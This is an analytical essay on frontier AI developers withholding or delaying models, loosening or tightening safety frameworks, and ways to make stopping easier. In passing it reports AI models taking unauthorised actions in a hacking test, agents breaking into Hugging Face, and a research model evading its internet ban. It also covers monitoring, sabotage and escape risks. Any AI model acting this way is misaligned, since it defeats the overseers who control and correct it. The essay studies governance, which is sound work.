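In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Around two months later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class. It still limited access to its most powerful models, and when it launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it restricted Mythos to organisations it had vetted. According to Freedom Bunker, which relayed a Reuters report, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back the Mythos models.

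Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. One of the incidents behind the pause involved Mythos 5, which took unauthorised actions during a hacking test by the AI Security Institute. The institute counted 19 such actions by AI models in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models in Anthropic's incidents were running without their normal hacking safeguards, but the company did not treat this as a reason to carry on as before. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work, "but neither is stopping".

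The pause in general releases that Anthropic disclosed on 30 November had a different cause. Business Today explained that the company had delayed some frontier models until it could better detect and prevent misuse. That reason doesn't imply that the models had failed a test. A model can behave well when its developer uses it and still be dangerous to sell if the developer can't tell which customers are planning an attack. Better detection could make such a model safe enough to release without changing its weights, so the pause may end without Anthropic having to abandon any of the models.

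Amodei did not name the models or give a date for their release. He described the delays as costly, but Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before he disclosed the pause, so it had new products to sell, and customers may not have expected another so soon. The cost will depend on how long the pause lasts and what competitors release during it. Google, for one, released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November.

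Delaying one model's full internal deployment may have required more restraint from Anthropic than the release pause, because it also limited what the company's own researchers could do with the model. Anthropic has not published how long the delay lasted or what the tests found.

Anthropic's motives are in dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. Critics quoted by Freedom Bunker accused it of presenting a missed schedule as restraint and seeking rules that would slow its rivals. thezvi took a middle view, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that requires sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

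### Is there always another model?

In five of the 11 cases in the table, the developer later released the model it had held back: GPT-2, the first Claude, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the open-weight model and GPT-6 Astra. In two more, Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, the developer released a closely related model. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update and went back to an earlier version. The other three cases have no known outcome.

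The number of abandoned models therefore depends on what counts as a model. If each version counts separately, OpenAI gave up at least GPT-6.1 and the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic never put Mythos Preview itself on general release. But no developer in the eight cases with known endings permanently gave up selling a model with similar abilities. Safety frameworks are supposed to make developers fix flaws before releasing a model, so a later release doesn't prove that the delay was for show.

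Developers have withheld some models for longer than the largest language models. In June 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, which could imitate a person's voice from a short recording, but did not publish the model or its code because of the risk of misuse. Meta had no business that depended on selling synthetic speech, so the example suggests that withholding a model is easier when a company doesn't need the revenue.

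The record fits the idea that a company can more easily withhold a model when it has a replacement, though it can't show that one is always necessary. A replacement can be an older model that still sells or a new one that will soon be ready. OpenAI had both when it cancelled GPT-6.1. Anthropic could sell other Claude models while it withheld Mythos Preview, and OpenAI could sell GPT-5.6 Sol while it worked on Astra. The main exception is the first Claude, which Anthropic held back when it had nothing else to sell and didn't yet have the commitments of a large company.

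Frontier developers now nearly always have a replacement, because they work on several models at once. Freedom Bunker noted that Anthropic's share-offering papers describe a continuous, overlapping release schedule as essential to staying at the frontier. Such a schedule makes each model easier to give up, as long as others keep coming, but it doesn't make it easier to stop the whole sequence, which the developers have not tried to do. After Amodei's first essay on slowing down, Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product head, said the company had called for "pacing, not pausing".

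A flaw shared by every model a company is developing would be a harder test. For example, the models might all deceive users, and the only fix might take a year. The company could keep selling its old models, but it would have no better version to promise customers in seven weeks. No case since 2025 with a known outcome resembles this. Anthropic's release pause could become such a test if its misuse detection proves much harder to improve than the company expects.

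The delays have become shorter over time. GPT-2 took almost nine months to reach full release and the first Claude took at least six, but none of the delays with known endings since 2025 lasted much longer than two months. Training costs rose over the same period, which fits a sunk-cost explanation, but competition also became much fiercer and developers got better at testing and repairing models. The open-weight model was delayed about three weeks and Astra about four, even though the open-weight model was much smaller and presumably far cheaper. There are too few cases, and their problems differ too much, to tell whether spending more made developers less patient.

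### The releases that leave no trace

The table may make developers look more cautious than they are, because outsiders are more likely to notice when a company holds back a model than when it releases one despite doubts. Customers ask why a launch date was missed, and the company may want credit for its caution. But if it overrules a worried employee and launches on time, outsiders learn about the doubts only if somebody talks, the company publishes them or something goes wrong.

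Suppose a company's executives have serious doubts about 20 models over several years. They hold back 5 and release 15. All 5 delays become public, but reporters find out about the doubts in only 3 of the 15 releases. An outsider would know of 8 of these models and conclude that the company had held back 63% of the models it doubted, when it had actually held back 25%.

The public learned about the hurried tests of GPT-4o in 2024 because three people spoke to the Washington Post. Details about Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, were also easy to miss. Anthropic's tests suggested that the model might help novices build biological weapons, so the company released it with stricter safeguards. Anthropic had promised in 2023 that by the time it reached this level of risk, it would have defined the next one in detail. Obsolete noticed that Anthropic had not kept the promise in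 its original form. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did define the capabilities that would trigger the next level. The main list of policy versions on Anthropic's website did not mention the change, but a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

Some doubts about a model's safety are public because its developer disclosed them. OpenAI acknowledged on the day it launched Astra that the model was harder to monitor. The disclosure makes Astra look worse than a model whose developer found the same problem and kept quiet, so the companies that publish the most may appear to take more risks than others.

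The record also leaves out some cases of restraint, because a developer can abandon a model without outsiders ever knowing it existed. Denain and Wu found that developers use part of their research computing on models they never release, though most of these are probably experiments or disappointing models rather than dangerous ones. If the executives in the example had also dropped 10 dangerous models in secret, they would have stopped 15 of 30, or half. An outsider's estimate of 63% would then happen to be much closer to the truth.

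Despite these gaps, the table is good evidence that developers can refuse to release a finished model, since one clear refusal is enough to show this. It can't show how often they refuse, because nobody outside the companies knows how many models raised serious doubts. And because developers had fairly little to lose by refusing in most of the known cases, those cases are weak evidence of what a developer would do if it had spent as much and had nothing else to sell.

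## Do limits set before training hold once the model exists?

Developers write safety frameworks partly to avoid deciding what counts as too dangerous when they already have a finished model to release. The rules have had some effect, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both built expensive safeguards that their frameworks called for. But companies can change their own rules, and both have loosened theirs. They made most of these changes before any known test result would have stopped a model, which suggests that the reason was competition or learning more than escalation of commitment. A change Anthropic made eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 may be an exception.

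### How a threshold binds a later decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. More dangerous capabilities would trigger stricter safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The models of 2023 needed ASL-2, and the first more dangerous ones would need ASL-3. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quoted the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

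OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need when it published the framework, so it committed to "halt further development" of any such model until it had.

A rule like this is most useful when developers write it before they know which model it will stop. Suppose the woman with the old car had decided before the inspection to scrap it if the mechanic found rust in the frame. When he finds some, she can still decide that only rust holes count, that the mark is dirt, or that sealant will make the frame safe. A developer can likewise rewrite the rule, interpret the test result generously, or declare its safeguards sufficient. Any of these may be the right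 decision, just as sealant is sometimes enough to make a frame safe.

Whether a company keeps its rule depends on the cheapest way around it. In an earlier example, a company that had promised to protect the public stood to gain $400 million by releasing its finished model. It would keep the promise if openly breaking it would cost $500 million in lost trust. But if it could rewrite the promise first and lose only $100 million from the criticism, it would do that and come out $300 million ahead.

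Executives have a large say at both companies. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which its leaders can accept or reject under a board committee's oversight.

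The law has begun to provide some outside enforcement. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim, which could have exposed it to millions of dollars in penalties. Such penalties are small next to a gain of $400 million. A law that punishes a company for breaking its published rules also gives the company a reason to loosen those rules beforehand.

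The table lists the main changes. Its last column matters most here, because escalation would lead developers to loosen a rule after an unwelcome result.

| Date | Change | Effect on the rules | Nearest model | Had a result threatened to stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic doubles the time allowed between full evaluations | Looser | None in particular | No known result |
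| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define each safety level in advance | Looser | 52 days before Claude Opus 4 | No known result |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI adds a clause on competitors | Looser | The day before o3 | No known result |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its security standard | Looser | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 | Possibly |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Looser | Two weeks after its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | No, but results were becoming harder to interpret |
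| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic lets its trust request outside reviews | Stricter | The month it withheld Claude Mythos Preview | Yes |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic revises its threshold for novel weapons | Unclear | Two weeks before Fable 5 | Unknown |
| August 2026 | OpenAI requires more isolation and monitoring | Stricter | Weeks before GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| By 18 November 2026 | OpenAI requires a safety review between stages | Stricter | After it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes |

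### Anthropic's changes before Claude Opus 4

Some loosening of limits looks like ordinary learning. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy updates that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to test often rather than well. A three-day delay would hardly have stopped a model, though relaxing a deadline after missing it does invite suspicion. The same revision also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that can speed up AI research.

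In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level by the time it reached the one below, the change that Obsolete later reported. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, so it would review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That is a sensible way to organise the work, but it also meant that Anthropic no longer had to define ASL-4 before releasing an ASL-3 model.

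On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security must stop from stealing a model's weights. The standard already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic extended this exclusion to all "sophisticated insiders" and anyone whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons. A novice who wanted help with a biological weapon would be more likely to trick the public model than to steal the weights, and few employees could steal them. The other danger at this level was models that could do a junior researcher's job. The main worry with those models was that they would commit sabotage themselves, which doesn't depend on theft.

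Critics replied that the exception covered any employee with access to systems that process the weights, which might include much of the technical staff. Hackers often get in through an employee's account, so leaving these employees out of the standard may also weaken protection against outsiders. The critics suspected that Anthropic lowered the standard because it had failed to meet the old one, though they acknowledged that it might have complied through temporary measures that were too costly to keep.

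Anthropic revised its policy three times in the 611 days between first publishing it and releasing Opus 4, and one of those revisions came in the last eight days. If the dates had been random, the chance of any revision falling in those eight days would have been only about 4%, so the launch probably prompted the change. But the launch was also the first time Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 to a real model, which is when a company would notice that a rule was unclear or too demanding.

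Anthropic also began preparing its safeguards before any of its models needed them, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic described more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to approve access to the weights, and the company had begun to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which would slow down anyone trying to copy a file as large as the weights.

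Withholding Opus 4 wouldn't have protected its weights from theft, because a thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model. If Anthropic fell short of the old security standard, it needed better security or fewer copies of the model, whether or not it released the model. This is still the closest documented case to a developer loosening a rule after an unwelcome result. Outsiders can't tell whether the old standard would have held back the release, because Anthropic hasn't published how its security compared with that standard.

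### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI revised its framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. A new clause allowed it to lower its safeguards in an area if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Refusing to help with an attack prevents less harm if anybody can get the same help from a rival's model.

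OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set out the conditions under which it would make the adjustment. The company would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. The article also reported a second change, which made tests for political disinformation voluntary.

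The conditions would stop OpenAI from lowering its standards to those of a careless rival. But if every careful developer adopted the same clause, they would all set their standards relative to those of the least careful developer. The framework also allows this to happen less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, and that ordinary judgement doesn't require a public acknowledgement.

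OpenAI doesn't seem to have used the clause to release a model it would otherwise have held back. It wrote in the same document that its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks, even without safeguards. It also didn't invoke the clause in its later posts about Astra, where doing so would have been an obvious move. OpenAI seems to have been preparing for competition rather than explaining away a bad result.

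### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026. Semafor described the old policy as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training at a given threshold unless it could be certain of safety. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

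Anthropic's main reason was that a developer that paused alone might make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen". Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) also mentioned ambiguous test results, slow progress by governments, and security requirements that one company might be unable to meet. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called protection against the most capable attackers "currently not possible".

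Many outsiders thought a promise had been broken. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that some now considered developers' safety commitments worthless and expected Anthropic to do little that would interfere with its business. The Wall Street Journal blamed competitive pressure, an explanation thezvi thought oversimplified but not wrong.

Whether Anthropic would reduce the risk of catastrophe by pausing when its rivals don't depends on numbers nobody knows. Suppose careless rivals create a 5% risk whatever Anthropic does. If Anthropic's models add one percentage point and its safety research removes two, the total is 4%, and a pause would raise it to 5%. If the research removes only half a point, the total is 5.5%, and a pause would lower it to 5%. People who have spent years on that research have reason to overrate it, and this mistake could lead them to keep developing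 models even if they ignored the money already spent.

Anthropic retained a commitment to delay in two situations, both involving a model able to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clearly has no close competitor, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If all its close competitors can make that case, it will delay until it can too. Neither commitment applies when competitors are close and some are careless, which may well be the most likely situation.

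Version 3.0 also added some checks. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to risks that other developers create, its board and its trust must explicitly approve the report, which gives people other than the chief executive a chance to refuse.

No known result would have stopped a model at the time, but Anthropic could foresee problems. Two weeks earlier, it had concluded that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet do a junior AI researcher's job, but admitted that ruling out this ability was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". A model that could do that job would have crossed a threshold that required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model being misaligned. Anthropic had already written a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the old rule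 probably wouldn't have stopped that model, though it might have stopped a later one.

Loosening a rule before a bad result is better evidence of competition than of escalation, but it doesn't rule out escalation in a broader sense. A company committed to building ever more capable models may remove a limit before any one model reaches it. Outsiders will then find it harder to detect a problem, because releasing a model that exceeds the old limit no longer breaks a pledge.

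Anthropic continued to hold models back, although it no longer had a general pledge to pause. It withheld Mythos Preview less than three months later and delayed pretraining in the autumn. In April 2026 it amended the policy to clarify that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. But its executives now have to make that choice each time, when a model is already trained or a run is ready to start, which is the situation a rule written in advance was supposed to avoid.

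### Rules that became stricter

In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its rules for training and testing after its agents broke into Hugging Face and its tests suggested that Astra might be a Critical model. It did so even though the stricter rules held up its own research, which is the opposite of what escalation of commitment would predict. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new requirements. Researchers had to run risky code in more isolated environments, and many Astra projects remained on hold until they could be moved there. OpenAI gave safety work priority in the move. It also required stronger evidence throughout training that a model was behaving as intended.

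OpenAI extended its automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that monitoring this work added about 20% to the computing the work used. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch it fell on those who wanted to delay.

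An incident a month later suggests that OpenAI did not apply the rule strictly. When the research model got around its internet ban on 20 September, the company took hours to stop it. That exceeded the 30-minute limit, if the limit applied to this case.

Outside observers mostly welcomed the August changes. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but that market pressure would help determine how long it lasted. He also argued that more researchers would have left without a pause, so OpenAI had a commercial reason for caution. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards, if followed, made pausing its most capable models unnecessary, though it too paused some training that summer.

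By November OpenAI had gone further. It explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. It also trains frontier models without live internet access. Anthropic mainly tightened oversight. Since April 2026 its trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewer.

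### Reading an ambiguous result

Even a fixed rule leaves room for judgement, because tests rarely show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies end.

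When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, the decision depends on the burden of proof. Suppose executives think there is a 30% chance that it has. They can release the model as it is under a rule that requires safeguards only when a crossing is more likely than not, but not under one that requires safeguards unless the chance is below 5%. Anthropic's policy has resembled the stricter rule since October 2024, requiring the company to show that a model is far enough below a threshold. OpenAI sets some indicative test scores in advance but makes the final decision by what it calls "holistic judgment".

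Commitment can distort that judgement, as early optimism did in the valve experiment. If the limit is a 5% risk, a small bias is enough to get a model approved when an impartial person would put its risk at 6%.

People also look harder for evidence against conclusions they dislike. In an experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992), people who believed that a medical self-test had given them bad news took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test. Each repeat may seem reasonable, but repeating a test only when the result is bad distorts the outcome. Suppose a single run of a test catches a dangerous model 70% of the time. If the company reruns a failed test up to two more times and accepts the first pass, it catches the model only 34% of the time, assuming the results are independent.

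In two prominent cases, developers who were unsure whether a model had crossed a limit chose caution. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 although it hadn't established that the model needed those protections. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. OpenAI began to treat Astra as if it had this ability, rather than keeping quiet and testing for longer in the hope of a better result, and confirmed 25 days later that it did.

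OpenAI's framework called for a halt at the Critical level until the company had specified what safeguards such a model needed, but OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra. This may have been consistent with the framework, since OpenAI hadn't yet declared Astra Critical and was introducing stricter controls. In April 2025, however, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had any Critical model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, and most of the text dated from 2023.

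OpenAI was therefore working out what a Critical model needed while Astra was waiting for release. It then announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. The safeguards may have been sufficient, but a company can interpret a test result cautiously and still be too optimistic about its safeguards. If OpenAI had published a detailed standard for Critical models before it trained Astra, outsiders could have checked Astra's safeguards against it.

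## What makes it easier to stop, and should the decision come before training?

A failing project is easier to stop when someone other than its managers decides, when the managers have agreed beforehand what would count as failure, or when they have another option ready. Researchers have tested such measures in laboratory experiments and at banks, but not at AI developers, which use only some of them. Deciding before training also helps because there is no model yet to defend, steal or misuse, but the developer knows much less about the model at that point.

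### Measures tested elsewhere

De-escalation means reducing or ending commitment to a failing course of action, and researchers also use the term for measures that make this easier. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared several such measures. Students chose which of a beer company's products should get extra marketing money, learned that their chosen product had sold badly, and decided how much more to give it. They gave it less if they had set minimum targets beforehand, if they expected others to judge their decision process rather than the outcome, or if failure seemed less threatening.

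Before training a model, an AI developer could write down which test results would stop its release. But in Boulding and colleagues' study of new products, such a rule worked better when someone other than the executives had written it. A manager who is already optimistic may set an easy target or find an excuse for missing it. Safety staff or outsiders should therefore write the criteria, rather than the team that will build the model.

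Judging executives by results tends to reward release. Suppose releasing a model has a 90% chance of earning $200 million and a 10% chance of losing $3 billion. On average, release loses $120 million, so the executive should hold the model back. But an executive who releases it will look successful nine times out of ten, while one who holds it back will always seem to have cost the company $200 million, because nobody sees the loss that release might have caused. A board could correct for this by judging the executive on what she knew and how she weighed it.

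Leaders can also make cancelling a launch less threatening by treating it as routine, which gives staff less reason to fear proposing it. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Sam Altman treated OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as "normal course".

Chip Heath's 1995 experiments on mental budgets suggest setting a limit on repairs. Before the test results arrive, a developer could decide how many weeks and how much computing to spend on fixing a flaw. However, Heath's participants sometimes stopped too early because they compared a project's whole cost with its whole benefit. The owner of the old car would make this mistake if she counted the cost of the engine when deciding whether to pay for a $1,000 weld. A worse outcome at an AI company would be for executives to release the flawed model once the repair budget runs out. The developer therefore also needs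 a rule that the model stays unreleased if the budget runs out before the flaw is fixed.

Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput studied what happens when the decision-maker changes in *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), which followed 132 California banks for nine years. After senior executives left, banks set aside more money for bad loans and wrote off more of them. Write-offs did not predict later departures, which counts against the idea that the executives had simply lost their jobs over bad loans. But new executives have a selfish reason to admit losses early, since people will blame their predecessors. The study can't fully separate this incentive from a fresh view of the loans.

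A developer could give the release decision to people who did not approve the training. No frontier developer is known to do this routinely. The closest known arrangement is the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with its advisory group and overseen by that committee, so it is unclear how often either takes part.

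Bringing in a new decision-maker only after bad news can make people reluctant to report bad news. In *Banking on Commitment* (2002), Gerry McNamara, Henry Moon and Philip Bromiley studied a bank that increased its monitoring and changed the decision-maker when staff rated a borrower as riskier. These steps reduced escalation, but staff became reluctant to rate a borrower as riskier because doing so would trigger the steps.

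The same could happen if a failed safety test moved the release decision to an independent panel. Suppose a developer's own teams would stop 60% of dangerous models, while a panel would stop 90% of those it saw. If the teams send only half of the dangerous models to the panel and give the rest a passing result, the developer stops 45%, down from 60% without a panel. A developer can avoid this by sending every frontier model to the panel, whatever its test results.

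A fallback helped Denver open its new airport after the automated baggage system failed. Ramiro Montealegre and Mark Keil (2000) describe the case in *De-escalating Information Technology Projects*. The airport was due to open in October 1993 with a system that carried bags in small automated carts. The system didn't work, and each day of delay cost the city roughly $1 million. In spring 1994 it mangled luggage in front of reporters. The mayor hired outside consultants, who recommended a conventional system as a fallback, and the city built one for about $50 million. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late.

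Each day of delay cost Denver $1 million, so the backup baggage system would pay for itself if it opened the airport about 50 days sooner. Montealegre and Keil describe how the city recognised the problem, re-examined the project, looked for an alternative and carried out an exit. The city could stop depending on the automated system without scrapping it, and part of that system went into service for one airline. This is a single case, though, and Montealegre and Keil chose it because the city did change course.

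OpenAI had a fallback plan of this kind for GPT-4o in 2024. A reusable base model helps in a similar way. OpenAI hoped to give GPT-6.1's base model further reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quoted. Cancelling the release therefore didn't mean discarding everything OpenAI had paid for, which should make the decision feel less wasteful.

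Denver's leaders had to postpone a public opening date several times. An AI developer could avoid this by not announcing a date until it has the test results. No experiment has tested that rule on AI releases, and no frontier developer is known to have adopted it. However, Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic has given no launch date for its next frontier model.

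| Measure | Arrangement at an AI developer | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New decision-maker | People who did not approve the training decide every release | No routine use, though the OpenAI Foundation's committee can halt a release |
| Targets set beforehand | Others write the stopping criteria before training | Partial use in safety frameworks, which the companies can change |
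| Judging the process | The board rewards a well-reasoned refusal as much as a good launch | None |
| Limit on repairs | The model stays unreleased when the repair budget runs out | None |
| Fallback | An older, tested version is ready to launch instead | OpenAI's plan for GPT-4o in 2024 |
| No public date | The company announces a launch only after the test results | No known rule |

### Deciding before there is a model

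Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and alignment first. Rojas reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

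Anthropic still lost time, though nobody had to give up a finished product. Amodei wrote that the company's smaller research projects would make up "some (but far from all)" of that time.

Amodei also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic wrote that rule for itself and has not published what would satisfy it. January is now a public date, and Anthropic would have to explain missing it. A specific target would be harder to reinterpret, such as a promise not to start until an outside team had spent a month trying to steal a model's weights and failed.

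An early decision has the disadvantage of relying on forecasts. Suppose forecasts flag 50% of the models that would prove dangerous and 20% of the safe ones, while tests on finished models flag 90% of the dangerous ones and only 5% of the safe ones. Suppose also that executives act on 90% of early warnings but only 40% of late ones, because they have more to lose once the model is trained.

| When the company decides | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
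|---|---|---|
| Before training only | 45% | 18% |
| Before release only | 36% | 2% |
| At both points | 65% | 20% |

The last row assumes the two sets of errors are independent. In this example, the early decision stops more dangerous models than the late one, despite using much worse information, but it also stops nine times as many safe ones.

How early and late decisions compare depends on how reluctant executives become to refuse release after training. If they acted on 80% of late warnings, the late decision alone would stop 72% of the dangerous models and only 4% of the safe ones. Making it easier to refuse release therefore reduces a company's need to decide before training. That need is greater if the company doubts it would be willing to refuse, especially since some risky projects are worth starting only if it can still do so.

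### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI proposed a checkpoint between those two decisions on 28 September 2026, the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence about a system's risks, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use.

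The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of what the proposed guidelines would contain. A developer would keep tamper-proof records of its agents' actions and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. It would set thresholds for blocking a run, and its monitors could pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would apply after the developer had paid for a base model.

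Staff may still resist stopping a half-finished training run. But they have less to lose than they would at launch, because customers aren't yet waiting and the developer can resume later from a saved copy. A series of smaller decisions could also give people practice in stopping, because major releases are too rare to provide it.

OpenAI called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" in September, and by November it listed safety cases among its new processes. The company both writes and judges its safety cases, so a team could produce a persuasive one for a run it already wants to continue. thezvi raised a similar worry about the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require. He didn't know how to specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game.

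### Pachocki's shared limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers agree on capability limits and promise not to cross one until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. According to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he thought AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that monitoring might not keep up.

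Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a small unit of text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives each correct token, so lower scores are better. A score of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.76 means about 47%.

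The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports how OpenAI's models scored on the company's own code, which it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, a range in which the typical probability would be about 50%.

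Developers can measure perplexity during pretraining and often predict it from smaller runs, so they could stop before a model crossed the limit instead of waiting for post-training and months of tests. A fixed number would also leave executives less room to interpret an awkward result.

But perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training, so a limit on perplexity alone would have missed it. Pachocki acknowledged this weakness and proposed using other measurements too. Companies also test on different data and divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

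Pachocki suggested a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning as one possible milestone. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that he had not decided which milestone to use, how to measure it or who would verify it. He also set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI lost some secrecy by publishing its scores, but it hasn't yet given up a model. It could even support a limit slightly beyond its next model while giving up almost nothing.

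If developers agreed on a limit, it would remove one of the main reasons to continue. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay used illustrative odds to argue that if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly and 60% when a rival does, Anthropic makes the world less safe by stopping alone. A shared limit wouldn't give the lead to that rival. It would also help if the odds were wrong, which is possible because every developer may believe that it is the careful one.

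### Harm from a model that stays inside

Refusing to release a trained model doesn't end the risk, because the model can still do harm inside the company or escape its controls. The Hugging Face break-in and the research model's evasion of its internet ban both happened during testing or training.

Rules for internal use can also be narrower than those for release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, when a model might get around human oversight.

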